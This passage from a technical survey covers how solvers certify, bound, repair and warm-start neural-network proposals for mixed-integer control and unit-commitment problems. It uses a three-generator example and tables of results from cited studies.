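A verdict of infeasible is also a proof if the continuous problem is linear, as it was when the solver rejected B and C. It proves only that the network's choice is infeasible, so other choices may still be feasible.

### Predicting a cover along with the answer

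Computing the lower bound takes most of the work, so a model could be trained to help with that too. Russo, Nair and colleagues (2023) did this with LAMPOS, introduced in *Learning for Online Mixed-Integer Model Predictive Control with Parametric Optimality Certificates*. The LAMPOS model predicts an integer solution and a cover, meaning a set of subproblems that together include every discrete choice. "B off" and "B on" form a cover, and so does the root by itself. The best schedule must be in one of the subproblems, so the lowest of their bounds is a lower bound for the whole problem.

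When branch-and-bound finishes, the subproblems at the ends of its search tree form a cover that is good enough to prove the answer. LAMPOS stores that cover and the optimal binaries for each training problem, and its model learns to predict both from the measured state. In operation, it adds one linear program with the binaries fixed at the predicted values and solves all the linear programs in parallel. The lowest cost among them is the lower bound LB, and the cheapest solution with whole-number binaries gives the upper bound UB. The controller accepts that solution if the gap is within a set tolerance:

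```
gap = (UB − LB) / |LB|
```

The choice of cover matters a great deal, as the generator example shows:

| Cover | Bounds of its subproblems | Proven gap for A and B | Proven gap for A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root only | $3,180 | 3.8% | 13.2% |
| C off, C on | $3,180, $3,440 | 3.8% | 13.2% |
| B off, B on | $3,566.67, $3,300 | 0% | 9.1% |

Splitting on C requires solving an extra linear program and gives no tighter bound than the root. But every gap in the table is guaranteed, whereas the conformal bounds in the previous section were only statistical. A poor prediction makes the bound looser but not false, because any cover gives a valid bound for any state.

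With the cover "B off, B on", the solution to the second subproblem also happens to be A and B, so LAMPOS would return the optimal schedule even if its model had proposed A and C. When the gap is too large or it finds no solution, LAMPOS continues with ordinary branch-and-bound from the subproblems it has already solved, starting with the one with the lowest bound.

Russo and colleagues prove that a cover and integer solution found for one state remain optimal for a set of states around it, so a limited stock of these pairs can be enough. They kept sampling training problems until they could say with 99.9% confidence that a new state had at most a 10% chance of needing a pair they had not seen. By their formula, this takes at least 16,600 samples. They then replaced covers that had too many subproblems with smaller ones to limit computation in operation.

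The LAMPOS experiments used a simulated robot among four obstacles, with horizons of 20 steps (320 binary variables) and 40 steps (640 binary variables). Each method had 50 milliseconds per decision. The gaps are averages over the feasible solutions each method found.

| Method | Gap, 20 steps | Timed out, 20 steps | Gap, 40 steps | Timed out, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMPOS | 4% | 0% | 7% | 18.6% |
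| Gurobi | under 0.001% | 0.8% | under 0.001% | 10.8% |
| Mosek | 16% | 0.2% | 20% | 22.7% |
| SCIP | 34% | 0% | – | 100% |

LAMPOS clearly beat SCIP and did better than Mosek, but the commercial solver Gurobi found nearly optimal solutions and timed out less often on the longer horizon. So the experiment doesn't show that a designer with a Gurobi licence should switch to LAMPOS. LAMPOS needs only a linear-programming solver for most decisions, which may matter more on a robot's own processor, but it also needs enough cores to solve the linear programs in parallel.

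A controller can also get a good cover without learning. Marcucci and Tedrake take the final cover from one control step and adapt it to the next. Their method drops the subproblems that conflict with the action just taken, shifts the rest forward by one time step, and leaves the binaries of the new last step free. It also keeps a lower bound for each subproblem, corrected for the difference between the predicted and the measured state. These bounds stay valid after a disturbance of any size, though they may become loose. A disturbance can make the old plan infeasible, so a controller has good reason to keep the proof from the previous step as well as the plan.

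### When time runs out

If a controller stops branch-and-bound early, it still gets the incumbent and the best lower bound so far. Together these limit how far the incumbent can be from optimal, but they don't prove that it is optimal. If the solver has no incumbent yet, it gives no verdict, and running out of time is not evidence that the problem is infeasible.

Branch-and-bound is especially likely to run out of time before certifying an answer when many options are similar. *Reducing Combinatorial Redundancy in Mixed-Integer MPC via Ranking-Based Feasible-Set Restriction* (Škegro, Wik and Zou, 2026) describes a simulated battery pack whose controller can bypass any of 20 cells. Many selections of, say, 15 cells have nearly the same predicted cost, so their bounds are too close together for the solver to discard them quickly. With a limit of one second per decision, the solver certified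 only 77.83% of its answers as optimal.

Škegro and colleagues then ranked the cells by health, charge and voltage, and let the solver choose only how many cells to use, starting from the top of the ranking. This cut the possible selections at each time step from as many as a million to at most 21. The solver now certified every answer as optimal, but only for the restricted problem. When the researchers solved both versions from the same states, the restriction raised the optimal cost by an average of 0.26% on one trajectory and 0.14% on another. The increase is small here, but someone who read only "optimal" in the solver's log would not know about it.

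A controller doesn't always need proof that its plan is optimal. In *Uniting Iteration Limits for Mixed-Integer Quadratic MPC*, Fina and Petersen (2026) switch between a search with a high limit on its number of steps and a search with a low one. The longer search finds a feasible plan, and the shorter one starts from it. They prove that the system settles at its target if the high-limit controller is stabilising by itself and the low-limit one converges once the system is close. The solver's status message doesn't show whether a given controller meets those conditions.

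Solvers can also crash. In tests for *Distributed Optimization of M-Convex Functions Subject to Linear Constraints via Continuous Relaxation* (2026), SCIP 10.0 with default settings aborted with a memory error on most of the larger problems. The researchers traced the error to one heuristic and switched it off, and SCIP then solved the same problems normally. They ran each solve in its own process and planned to record any crash as a solver failure, separately from timeouts. A controller should handle crashes the same way, because getting no answer from the solver doesn't refute the proposal.

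### When the remaining problem is nonconvex

Everything so far relies on the continuous problem being easy to solve once the binaries are fixed. It is not easy for the box-pushing robot and the chiller plant in the previous section. For such problems, engineers often use a local solver, which improves a starting point by small steps until no small step helps.

A local solver can prove a proposal feasible by finding a feasible plan, but as with the box-pushing robot, its failure to find one doesn't prove the proposal infeasible. Suppose a proposal works if some x between −2 and 3 satisfies x³ − 3x ≥ 3. A local solver that starts at x = −1.5 climbs to x = −1, where the left side is 2. Every small step from there lowers the left side, so the solver stops and reports that it found no feasible point. The proposal does work, though, because the left side is 18 at x = 3.

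Proving that no solution exists requires a bound that holds over a whole range of x, and branch-and-bound can supply one by splitting the continuous variable as well. For example, x³ − 3x = 3 has no solution between −2 and 1. On that range x³ is at most 1 and −3x is at most 6, so the left side is at most 7, which is too loose a bound to rule out 3. Splitting the range at −1.5, −1.25, −1 and −0.5 gives five pieces, and the same calculation shows that the left side is at most 2.875 on every piece, which proves that there is no solution.

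The number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of continuous variables, and a robot's plan may have hundreds of them. *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) replaces the nonlinear dynamics with convex relaxations and uses branch-and-bound to calculate an upper bound on how far a neural-network controller's cost can be above the optimum over a region of states. This bound may be conservative. The guarantee also requires the network's plans to satisfy the original nonlinear constraints, which the bound on cost does not establish.

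### Numerical tolerances

Most solvers check constraints only approximately, even on linear problems, because they use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. They therefore have to accept solutions that slightly violate the constraints. According to *A Compact Weight-Space Integer Programming Formulation for Balanced Minimum Evolution* (2026), Gurobi by default allows a constraint to be violated by up to 0.000001 and treats a binary variable as whole if it is within 0.00001 of a whole number.

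The harm this does depends on the model. In the three-generator example, unit C's upper limit is pC ≤ 30·uC. If the solver accepts uC = 0.00001 as zero, the "off" generator can produce a negligible 0.0003 MW. Suppose an engineer instead writes pC ≤ 1,000,000·uC and states the 30 MW limit separately. The two versions are equivalent when uC is exactly 0 or 1, but at uC = 0.00001 the "off" generator can now deliver 10 MW while incurring only a tenth of a cent of its $100 hourly charge.

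The obstacle constraints can fail in the same way. If M is 1,000,000 and d1 is 0.99999, which the solver counts as 1, the rule "x ≤ 4" becomes x ≤ 14 and no longer restricts the robot. A second binary at 0.00001 keeps the sum of the four at 1, so the solver would accept a plan that goes through the obstacle. If M is 10, the same error moves the obstacle's edge by 0.0001.

Checking a proposal avoids much of this problem. The checker fixes the binaries at exactly 0 or 1, so only the tolerance on the constraints remains. For a constraint written in megawatts, a tolerance of 0.000001 is one watt, and a designer can allow for that by tightening the constraint slightly. The danger is greater when the solver searches for its own answer or has to prove a bound.

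Rejections depend on tolerances too. Naik and Bemporad's solver declares a relaxation infeasible when certain computed quantities pass a threshold. If the threshold is too loose, the solver could discard a case that contains the best solution. (Programs that verify neural networks in advance have similar trouble with rounding.)

### Certificates that another program can check

A feasible plan is its own certificate, because a short program can put its values into the constraints and test them. A claim of optimality is harder to check, since it concerns all the plans that the solver didn't return. For the generator example, though, the whole proof fits in two lines:

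```
B off:  cost ≥ 25·pA + 53.33·pC                ≥ 6,400 − 28.33·pA  ≥ 3,566.67
B on:   cost ≥ 25·pA + 30·pB + 53.33·pC + 200  ≥ 3,800 − 5·pA      ≥ 3,300
```

The coefficients 53.33 and 28.33 are rounded from 160/3 and 85/3. Each line adds up constraints of the original problem. For example, pA ≤ 100·uA means that A's hourly charge adds at least $5 for every megawatt it produces, which raises its cost from $20 to at least $25. The middle step uses the demand of 120 MW, and the last one uses A's limit of 100 MW. Since B must be off or on, no schedule costs less than $3,300. A reader can check this without knowing how the solver found it.

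*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced VIPR, a file format for proofs of this kind. A VIPR file lists the problem's constraints and then a series of derived inequalities, each with the reason it holds. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes the three kinds of step that the format allows. Two appear above: adding constraints with suitable weights, and combining the results of two cases. The third is rounding. B and C can supply at most 80 MW, so 100·uA must be at least 40 and uA at least 0.4. Because uA is a whole number, it must be 1.

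*Safe and Verified Gomory Mixed Integer Cuts in a Rational MIP Framework* (2023) argues that a modern solver is too large and complicated for anyone to prove its code correct, so it is more realistic to certify each answer. The program that checks these certificates can be small. Hojny and colleagues list one checker written in C++ and another that has been formally verified. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) instead checks certificates with a different kind of solver, built for logical formulas that contain arithmetic.

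Such a proof works only if the arithmetic is exact. SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, can solve mixed-integer linear programs in exact rational arithmetic and write a VIPR certificate. To save time, it uses floating-point numbers in many places, but always rounds in the direction that keeps a bound valid. When a heuristic produces a candidate solution, SCIP rounds and fixes the integer variables, then solves the remaining linear program exactly. SCIP could check a network's proposal in the same way.

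Hojny and colleagues found that SCIP's exact mode was roughly ten times slower than its default mode on 350 benchmark runs that at least one version of SCIP finished within two hours. The default mode finished 342 of them and the exact mode 161. The exact mode also handles only linear problems, which excludes the quadratic costs common in robotics. Its certificate covers the problem after presolving, the stage in which a solver simplifies its input, so an error at that stage could go unnoticed in the lower bound. SCIP does write a separate certificate that the final solution is feasible in the original problem.

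A solver takes longer when it also has to write down a proof of its result. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) used SCIP to settle a case of a mathematical problem, split into 38 parts. Total computing time rose from about 5 hours to 11.5 when SCIP also produced certificates, which came to 14 GB. Checking them took only 33 minutes. Proofs of this size are useful for auditing a controller's model or its training data, but they take too long to produce for a decision due in 50 milliseconds.

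A method that needs less computation may be enough for control. The weights in the two-line proof come from the solver, and they don't have to be perfect. If rounding turned 53.33 into 53 in the first line, the same steps would give a bound of $3,560, slightly weaker but still true and still above $3,300. The 2026 work on balanced minimum evolution uses this property. It takes the weights from an ordinary solver, sets any with the wrong sign to zero, and recomputes the bound in exact arithmetic. *Exact Optimality Certification of QPLIB 2096 through Complete Set Partitioning* (2026) similarly allows an ordinary solver to suggest a solution to one benchmark problem, but disregards the solver's status message until exact checks of the values and bounds succeed.

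### Bounding the solver's time in advance

A certificate can show that an answer is right, but not that the solver will find it before the deadline. For small problems, the longest search can be worked out in advance. *A Unifying Complexity-Certification Framework for Branch-and-Bound Algorithms* (Shoja, Arnström and Axehill, 2025) does this using the fact that a branch-and-bound program with fixed rules always takes the same steps for the same measured state.

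The method starts with the set of all states the controller might meet and follows the solver's search for all of them at once. When the solver would discard a case for some states but branch for others, the method splits the set and follows each part separately. Each final region has its own count of subproblems (nodes) and of iterations (the steps inside the relaxations). The largest count is the worst case, and it is exact for linear costs. For quadratic costs, the boundaries between regions are curved, and the method approximates them in a way that can overestimate the count but not underestimate it. In random tests, it overestimated the number of iterations by about 4% to 8%.

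They applied it to a cart that balances a pole next to a wall. The row with 12 binaries comes from a companion paper, *Parallel Domain-Decomposition Algorithms for Complexity Certification of Branch-and-Bound Algorithms* (2025), by the same researchers:

| Binary variables | Most nodes | Most iterations | Time to certify (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 22 | 6 |
| 6 | 47 | 76 | 45 |
| 8 | 68 | 134 | 122 |
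| 10 | 76 | 198 | 635 |
| 12 | 78 | 250 | 1,312 |

A complete search tree for 12 binary variables has 8,191 nodes, so a guarantee of at most 78 nodes is a much tighter bound. The average search is shorter, at about 22 nodes for ten binary variables.

The main obstacle is certification time. Ten processors in parallel reduced the time in the last row from 1,312 seconds to 213. On a computing cluster, the researchers certified random problems with up to 30 binaries, but the cart-pole problem that Cauligi and colleagues gave to their network has 40, and the generator schedule has 3,672. The guarantee also applies only to the exact algorithm analysed, so it does not carry over to a commercial solver with its many heuristics. It is expressed in steps, which an engineer still has to convert into milliseconds on a particular processor.

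Using a neural network's proposal as the first incumbent in branch-and-bound should not weaken the guarantee. If the branching rules and search order are fixed, a better first incumbent can only remove nodes from the search tree. But the worst case may not improve much, because it includes states where the proposal is useless.

If the controller only checks feasibility and cost for fixed binaries, it needs a time bound for a single continuous problem, which is easier to get. *A Time-certified Predictor-corrector IPM Algorithm for Box-QP* (Wu, Che and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for quadratic programs in which each variable has only its own upper and lower limit. Its maximum number of iterations is known and grows with the square root of the number of variables. Such a problem always has a feasible point, so the result bounds the time needed to find the best continuous values but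 doesn't help decide whether feasible values exist.

A designer can also limit the full search directly by stopping the solver after a fixed number of nodes, and Shoja and colleagues show that their analysis covers this case. The limit keeps the worst-case time short, but some searches will end with a gap or without any feasible decision.

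## How a rejected proposal is repaired

When the solver rejects a proposal, the controller still needs a feasible decision before the next step. Finding one is an optimisation problem with the same constraints as the original. Its objective can be the cost, as before, or the distance from the proposal. (Repair in this sense changes the decision and leaves the network's weights alone.)

### The nearest repair and the cheapest one

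Suppose the network proposes running only A in the three-generator example. A can produce at most 100 MW and demand is 120 MW, so the solver rejects the proposal. The usual measure of distance is the number of binary variables that change:

```
distance = (1 − uA) + uB + uC
```

Turning on either B or C covers the shortfall with one change, so both repairs are equally close to the rejected proposal. A and B together cost $3,300, while A and C cost $3,600, so the repair program should break the tie by cost.

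The nearest repair can also be needlessly expensive. If the network proposes B and C, which together reach only 80 MW, the only feasible choice one change away is to run all three generators for $3,700. Running A and B takes two changes but costs $400 less. A compromise is to minimise cost within a limited number of changes, which gives $3,700 with a limit of one and $3,300 with a limit of two. For schedules with thousands of variables, Fritz, Makrides and colleagues suggest a limit of, for example, 20 changes in *Learning to Fix* (2026). A tight limit keeps the search short, which makes sense if the network is usually almost right, but it may leave no feasible choice.

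### Ruling out failed choices

A repair program that tries one choice after another needs a record of what has already failed. It can add a constraint, or cut, that requires a distance of at least 1 from the rejected proposal:

```
(1 − uA) + uB + uC ≥ 1
```

This cut excludes just the choice "A only", so four other infeasible choices remain. On a schedule with 3,672 binary variables, excluding one choice at a time could take too long to be practical.

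The failed linear program contains enough information for a better cut. The three outputs must add up to 120 MW, and each output is at most the unit's capacity times its on/off variable. Adding these constraints together gives

```
100·uA + 50·uB + 30·uC ≥ 120
```

which excludes every choice too small for demand. In this example, those are all five infeasible choices, and the three feasible ones still satisfy the cut. When a linear program is infeasible, a solver can return the weights with which its constraints add up to a contradiction. The same weights then give a constraint that is valid for every on/off choice, an idea known as Benders decomposition. A failed local search yields no such cut.

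### Repair by rules

Even with good cuts, an exact repair can take as long as solving the original problem, because finding even one feasible solution may be hard. An engineer who knows the system can often write rules that find one quickly.

Za'ter and colleagues did this for EPRI's AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment competition, where they finished fourth among 123 teams. The 51-generator, 72-hour schedules mentioned earlier come from this competition, which used a simplified version of the Irish power system that also has hydro plants and batteries.

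Their rules work in three passes. The first lengthens any on or off period that is shorter than the generator allows, then turns on the cheapest available generators hour by hour until there is enough capacity. The second turns off the most expensive generators wherever there is a surplus, if the minimum running times allow it, and solves a linear program to confirm that the schedule works. The third trims the first and last hours of running periods in which a generator barely produces more than its minimum. Applied to the proposal "B and C", the first pass would turn on A and the second would turn off C, which gives the optimal schedule that the nearest repair did not produce.

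Za'ter and colleagues tested the rules with and without a solver on 500 problems. A warm-started solver receives the schedule as a starting point. In some versions, it also had to keep the decisions the network was most confident about. The costs and times are relative to running the open-source solver HiGHS alone.

| Method | Feasible | Median cost ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw proposals | 31.6% | 1.0040 | 0.03% |
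| Rules | 100% | 1.0025 | 0.16% |
| Warm-started solve | 77.6% | 1.0020 | 5.80% |
| Warm-started solve, confident decisions fixed | 98.6% | 1.0008 | 1.56% |
| Rules and warm-started solve | 100% | 1.0020 | 5.34% |
| Rules and warm-started solve, confident decisions fixed | 100% | 1.0007 | 1.46% |

The rules alone made every schedule feasible, and the solver mainly lowered the cost. In about a fifth of the problems, the full method found a cheaper schedule than HiGHS did alone. This is possible because HiGHS could stop within 0.25% of the optimum.

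The 77.6% in the third row is odd, because a solver that can change every variable should always reach a feasible schedule, given enough time. The solver may sometimes have run out of time, since the smaller problem in the row below was feasible more often, but Za'ter and colleagues do not explain the figure.

The network was also trained to make errors that are easy to repair. A missing generator can make a schedule infeasible, while an extra one only costs money, so the training score penalised missing generators 1.5 times as heavily as extra ones.

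Rules handle only the situations their author thought of, so they are not guaranteed to repair every proposal. At a demand of 35 MW, the proposal "A only" has more than enough capacity, but A cannot produce less than 40 MW. A rule that checks only capacity would leave the proposal unchanged. The linear program would detect the error but would not identify which generator to run instead. The tests also used perfect forecasts and a system without transmission limits, and Za'ter and colleagues say their results don't show how well the method would work on a more complex network.

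### Learning the correction

Repair rules have to be rewritten for every application. In *Learning to Optimize for Mixed-Integer Non-linear Programming with Feasibility Guarantees*, Tang, Khalil and Drgoňa (2024) train a network to do the correction instead. One network outputs a solution with fractional values, and a second, the correction layer, decides whether to round each integer variable up or down, depending on the problem. If the rounded solution breaks a constraint, the program estimates how changing the fractional values would affect the total violation, moves them a small step in the direction that reduces it, and rounds again. It repeats this until no violation is left.

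On the largest test problems, with 20,000 variables and four constraints, two versions of the correction layer gave feasible solutions in 76% and 66% of cases. With the repeated steps, both reached 100%, in less than a tenth of a second per problem. But the solutions can be far from optimal. On a quadratic problem with 100 integer variables, where lower values are better, the repaired solutions averaged −13.65 at best. The commercial solver Gurobi reached −20.79 but took about 20 minutes.

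Tang and colleagues prove that the steps converge to a feasible solution under certain conditions. One is that the steps never reach a point where a constraint is still violated but no small change reduces the violation. The local solver got stuck at such a point, x = −1, in the earlier example of x³ − 3x ≥ 3. The proof also assumes that the correction layer is smooth, but rounding isn't. The 100% is therefore good evidence about those test problems, but a controller would still have to check each answer and limit the number of steps.

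Another approach corrects the fractional values before rounding them. *Constrained Graph Diffusion for Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) describes a method that moves a network's output to the nearest fractional point that satisfies the relaxed constraints, a step called projection. Rounding can undo this correction. Suppose a network gives A, B and C the values 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Their combined capacity is 116 MW, and projection raises the values to about 0.93, 0.41 and 0.21, which is just enough for 120 MW. But rounding turns them into "A only". The method therefore allows a problem-specific repair after rounding. A solver then computes the best continuous values for the resulting choice.

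### Trying other candidates

If the first proposal fails, the next one may work, so CoCo tries its ranked strategies in order. In the cart-pole tests, it rarely needed a second attempt. The results for generator schedules are less convincing.

Fritz and colleagues, who won the EPRI competition, tested an existing method that stores past problems with their optimal schedules. For each new problem, it looks up the 50 most similar ones, solves a linear program for each of their schedules and uses the cheapest feasible result. It found a feasible schedule for all 525 test problems and took about 10 seconds on average, compared with 60 for a full solve. Averaging the stored schedules and rounding to get a single proposal produced a feasible schedule in only 58 cases.

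However, the average optimality gap was 5.4% and the worst was 90%. Fritz and colleagues measure the gap as a share of the schedule's own cost, so a 90% gap means the schedule costs ten times the lower bound. Such costs probably arise because the model allows demand to go unserved at a very high price. A "feasible" schedule in these tests may therefore leave some customers without power.

The same method had done much better in its original tests, where the gap was rarely above 0.1%. Those schedules covered 24 hours instead of 72, and Fritz and colleagues suspect that errors have more time to accumulate over the longer horizon.

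### Fixing some decisions and solving for the rest

A proposal that fails as a whole may still be mostly right. The controller can keep the decisions about which the network is confident and let the solver choose the others. Every variable it fixes makes the remaining problem smaller, but one wrong choice can be expensive:

| Fixed decisions | Best remaining choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| C off | A and B | $3,300 |
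| C on | A and C | $3,600 |
| B and C off | None | Infeasible |

Forcing C on makes the best answer 9.1% more expensive, yet the solver will report that answer as optimal, as it did for the restricted battery problem. A lower bound for the original problem, such as the one from the root relaxation, is needed to limit how far the answer could be from the true optimum. An infeasible reduced problem shows only that at least one fixed decision is wrong, so the controller has to free some of the variables and solve again.

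*Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems* (2019) gave an early measure of the trade-off between speed and guaranteed optimality. Its aids made a solver 4.3 times faster with the guarantee and 10.2 times faster without it. In the tests, the schedules produced without the guarantee were no worse.

A solver can also correct wrongly fixed variables later. The method in *Towards Solving Polynomial-Objective Integer Programming with Hypergraph Neural Networks* (2026) first fixes promising variables to get a feasible solution, then searches its neighbourhood for better ones. If the first round wrongly forces C on and returns A and C, a second round that keeps A on but frees B and C will find A and B.

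### Choosing which decisions to fix

Most methods fix a generator's on/off decision when the predicted probability that it is on is above one set threshold, such as 90%, or below another, such as 10%. Fritz and colleagues argue that the thresholds should differ between generators, because some mistakes barely affect the cost and others make the schedule useless.

Their method sets the thresholds before deployment, using solved validation problems. It starts with thresholds that fix almost every decision and checks whether each problem still has a schedule within a chosen cost tolerance. If one doesn't, a repair program finds the smallest set of fixed decisions to free so that such a schedule exists. It then adds a cut to exclude that set and searches for another, collecting up to ten sets. The thresholds must widen enough to free at least one of these sets.

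Suppose the thresholds fix B and C off in one validation problem. With a 1% tolerance, the schedule may cost at most $3,333, so the method has to free B. With a 10% tolerance, the limit is $3,630, and freeing C instead would also work. The method can then free whichever one leaves fewer decisions to the solver across all the problems.

The main results use the same stored schedules as before to estimate the probabilities:

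| Decisions fixed | Feasible | Average gap | Worst gap | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.19% | 0.25% | 1 |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 100% | 2.73% | 96.04% | 13.9 |
| Below 1% or above 99% | 100% | 0.21% | 1.13% | 4.1 |
| Tuned thresholds, 10% tolerance | 98.67% | 1.56% | 74.35% | 60.3 |
| Tuned thresholds, 1% tolerance | 99.81% | 0.48% | 6.63% | 20.8 |

With the 1% tolerance, the method had a mean gap of 0.48%. Its speed-up over the full solve, calculated for each problem and then averaged, was a factor of 20.8. The average solve time fell by a factor of about 13, from 60 seconds to 4.7, but the slowest solve still took 96 seconds.

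The tolerance is guaranteed only for the validation problems. On new problems, the worst gap was 6.63%, and one of the 525 schedules was infeasible because the fixed decisions violated the minimum on and off times. Fritz and colleagues suggest preventing this by first correcting each generator's schedule separately, much as the first rule-based pass does.

The version they entered in the competition estimated the probabilities with decision trees. With the same tolerance, it was faster, at 52.7 times the speed of the full solve, and had a mean gap of 0.33%, but only 98.1% of its schedules were feasible.

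### Whether the network's confidence is reliable

Partial fixing works only if the network is rarely wrong when it is confident. Pramita and O'Sullivan examined this in October 2026 with networks trained by reinforcement learning on the EPRI data.

Networks trained from scratch were of little use, running about twice as many generators as the optimal schedule at 39% to 64% higher cost. Pramita and O'Sullivan attribute this to the random choices the networks make during training to explore alternatives. These choices sometimes turn off a generator the system needs, and each megawatt-hour of unserved demand costs $12,533. A spare generator typically costs $1,000 to $3,000 an hour, so running spares saves money during training, but the networks keep running them after the random choices stop.

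One test of the explanation added random switching to the training of a network that had started with few spares. Without the switching, the network ran an average of 15 generators. The average rose to 17.2 with a 2% chance of flipping each decision and to 19.1 with a 20% chance. The effect was clear, but smaller than predicted at high switching rates.

A better method was to train the network to imitate a solver's schedules and then fine-tune it in small steps on the cost of its own decisions. After imitation alone, the network copied almost all of the solver's decisions, but every schedule it produced left some demand unserved. In both stages, the program masks switches that would break the minimum on and off times, which is closer to shielding than to repair.

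Pramita and O'Sullivan then fixed generators off wherever a network predicted with near certainty that they should be off. They left the "on" decisions free because fixing those had raised costs by 1.6% in a small trial. To compare the two networks fairly, they fixed exactly as many decisions with the imitating network as with the fine-tuned one. They measured the extra cost against the best schedule that any unrestricted solve found.

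| Network | Decisions fixed | Speed-up | Average extra cost | Worst extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 59% | 3.8 | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Imitation only | 59% | 4.9 | 0.15% | 8.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 64% | 6.6 | 0.19% | 4.5% |
| Imitation only | 64% | 8.8 | 0.60% | 27.9% |
| Fine-tuned | 66% | 8.5 | 0.25% | 5.5% |

The gap between 1.1% and 8.9% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 8.9% came from one of three training runs and the other two were no worse than the fine-tuned network. The difference is much clearer when 64% of decisions are fixed, where the imitating network's worst case was at least 15.7% in every run. The fine-tuned network also does better at similar speeds. Its 8.5-fold setting has less than half the average extra cost of the imitating network's 8.8-fold setting, and a much lower worst case.

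The study covers only the competition's thermal generators, not its hydro plants and batteries. It treats the grid as a single point with no transmission lines and assumes perfect forecasts of demand, wind and sun. With uncertain forecasts, some of the spare generators would be useful as reserve. The speed-ups are for HiGHS on one processor thread with a 100-second limit, so they can't be compared directly with those of Fritz and colleagues, who used Gurobi on the full system.

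### Falling back to a full solve

A controller can also use the proposal as a starting point, called a warm start, and leave every variable free. This keeps the exact solver's guarantees, but in Pramita and O'Sullivan's tests, it made the solver only 1.1 to 1.2 times faster.

Warm starts improved the schedules HiGHS returned when it ran out of time. Without a warm start, HiGHS reached its time limit on 42% of the problems, and its schedules cost on average 2.37% more than the best known. Starting from the fine-tuned network's schedule reduced the average excess cost to 0.07%. A simple rule that turns on generators in order of cost, until there is 10% more capacity than demand, reduced it to 0.10%, so most of this benefit does not require a neural network.

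In *Reinforcement Learning and Mixed-Integer Programming for Power Plant Scheduling* (2022), O'Malley, de Mars and colleagues used warm starts to get a choice of schedules from a solver. Their network's own schedules for 50 generators cost on average twice as much as the solver's, but the network could produce many different ones in seconds. They started eight solves from eight of these schedules and simulated the results under many possible wind and demand patterns. Choosing the best of the eight results reduced the cost of uncertainty, meaning the extra cost compared with perfect forecasts, by 0.3%. The abstract describes this as 0.3% of total operating costs, but the stated saving of $110,000 a year is about 0.015% of that total and matches only 0.3% of the cost of uncertainty.

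In control, the fallback matters more for feasibility than for cost. *Fast Non-Parametric Learning to Accelerate Mixed-Integer Programming for Hybrid Model Predictive Control* (Zhu and Martius, 2019) tests an early example, LNMS, on simulated carts and pendulums that hit walls. LNMS stores states the system has visited, each with a mode sequence that specifies whether the object is touching a wall at each time step. For a new state, LNMS looks up the nearest stored state and gives its mode sequence to the solver. If the sequence is feasible, the solver only has to solve a quick continuous problem. If it isn't, the solver searches for another sequence, and LNMS stores the result.

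LNMS therefore finds a feasible plan whenever the full solver would find one. The microgrid controller that Oliveira da Silva and colleagues tested had no full solver to fall back on. Zhu and Martius also prove that LNMS needs the full search less often as it stores more states, if new states come from the same distribution as the old ones.

LNMS stops at the first feasible plan, so that plan may not be optimal. With one wall, the cart moved just as it did under the exact controller, but the pendulum did not, because LNMS kept reusing sequences that were feasible but not the best. To address this, Zhu and Martius re-solve stored problems when there is time and replace the sequences with better ones.

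The guarantee of feasibility also depends on the solver having enough time. For a cart between two walls, Zhu and Martius gave the solver up to five seconds per solve, but the cart model advances in steps of 0.01 seconds. The simulation can pause until the solver finishes, but a real cart would keep moving for up to 500 steps, so its controller would need a safe action ready before the search begins.

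## Why a feasible action can still lead to danger later

A check that covers only the current step can finish on time and still approve a dangerous action. Suppose the three generators must meet demand of 120 MW in the first hour and 170 MW in the second, and a unit that is off in the first hour cannot run in the second.

| Units on in the first hour | Cost of the first hour | Maximum output in the second hour |
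|---|---|---|
| A, B | $3,300 | 150 MW |
| A, C | $3,600 | 130 MW |
| A, B, C | $3,700 | 180 MW |

A check that covers only the first hour accepts running just units A and B, and can even prove that choice optimal. An hour later the system is 20 MW short, and no repair exists because C cannot start in time. The second hour is feasible only if all three units run in the first, which costs an extra $400 that seems unnecessary when the first hour is considered alone.

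Planning two hours ahead would fix this case, but the same problem can then happen in the third hour. Every plan has a last step, and the plan's constraints don't cover what happens after that step.

### Recursive feasibility and invariant sets

A feasible action can still lead to danger later if the controller lacks recursive feasibility. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines this property as a guarantee that if the controller's problem has a solution at one step, it has a solution at every later step. Designers usually ensure this by requiring each plan to end in an invariant set, a set of permitted states from which some allowed action always keeps the system inside the set.

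In the generator example, suppose that the start-up rule applies every hour and that later demand always lies between 70 and 180 MW. The three units together can meet any demand in that range, so the state "all three on" is an invariant set by itself. A one-hour check that also requires the hour to end in this state rejects running only A and B. If demand in the second hour is only 140 MW, A and B could have met it, and the guarantee costs $400 with no benefit that day.

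Invariant sets are less obvious when a system has momentum. For example, a robot on a grid is driving towards a wall. At each step it can keep its speed or change it by one, up to a maximum of 4, and then it moves that many cells. It has five free cells ahead and a speed of 3, and a network proposes speeding up to 4. That leaves one free cell, so the next position is feasible. But the robot can then slow down only to 3, so it hits the wall.

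A program can find the invariant set by elimination. It starts with every state in front of the wall and deletes those from which every action hits the wall or leads to a deleted state. It repeats this until nothing changes. The table gives the number of free cells that the robot needs in order to remain in the set:

| Speed | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
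| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A fourth round deletes nothing. A robot that satisfies the last column can always brake in time, and one that doesn't will crash whatever it does.

Li and colleagues use the same kind of elimination when the model of the system is itself a neural network. They divide the state space into small boxes and use mixed-integer programs to test whether an allowed action brings each box back into the remaining set. The elimination always ends, because the number of boxes is finite, but that number grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 boxes and six give a trillion. Larger boxes save computation but tend to leave a smaller set. (Many shields rely on a similar set, which designers compute as a game against the environment.)

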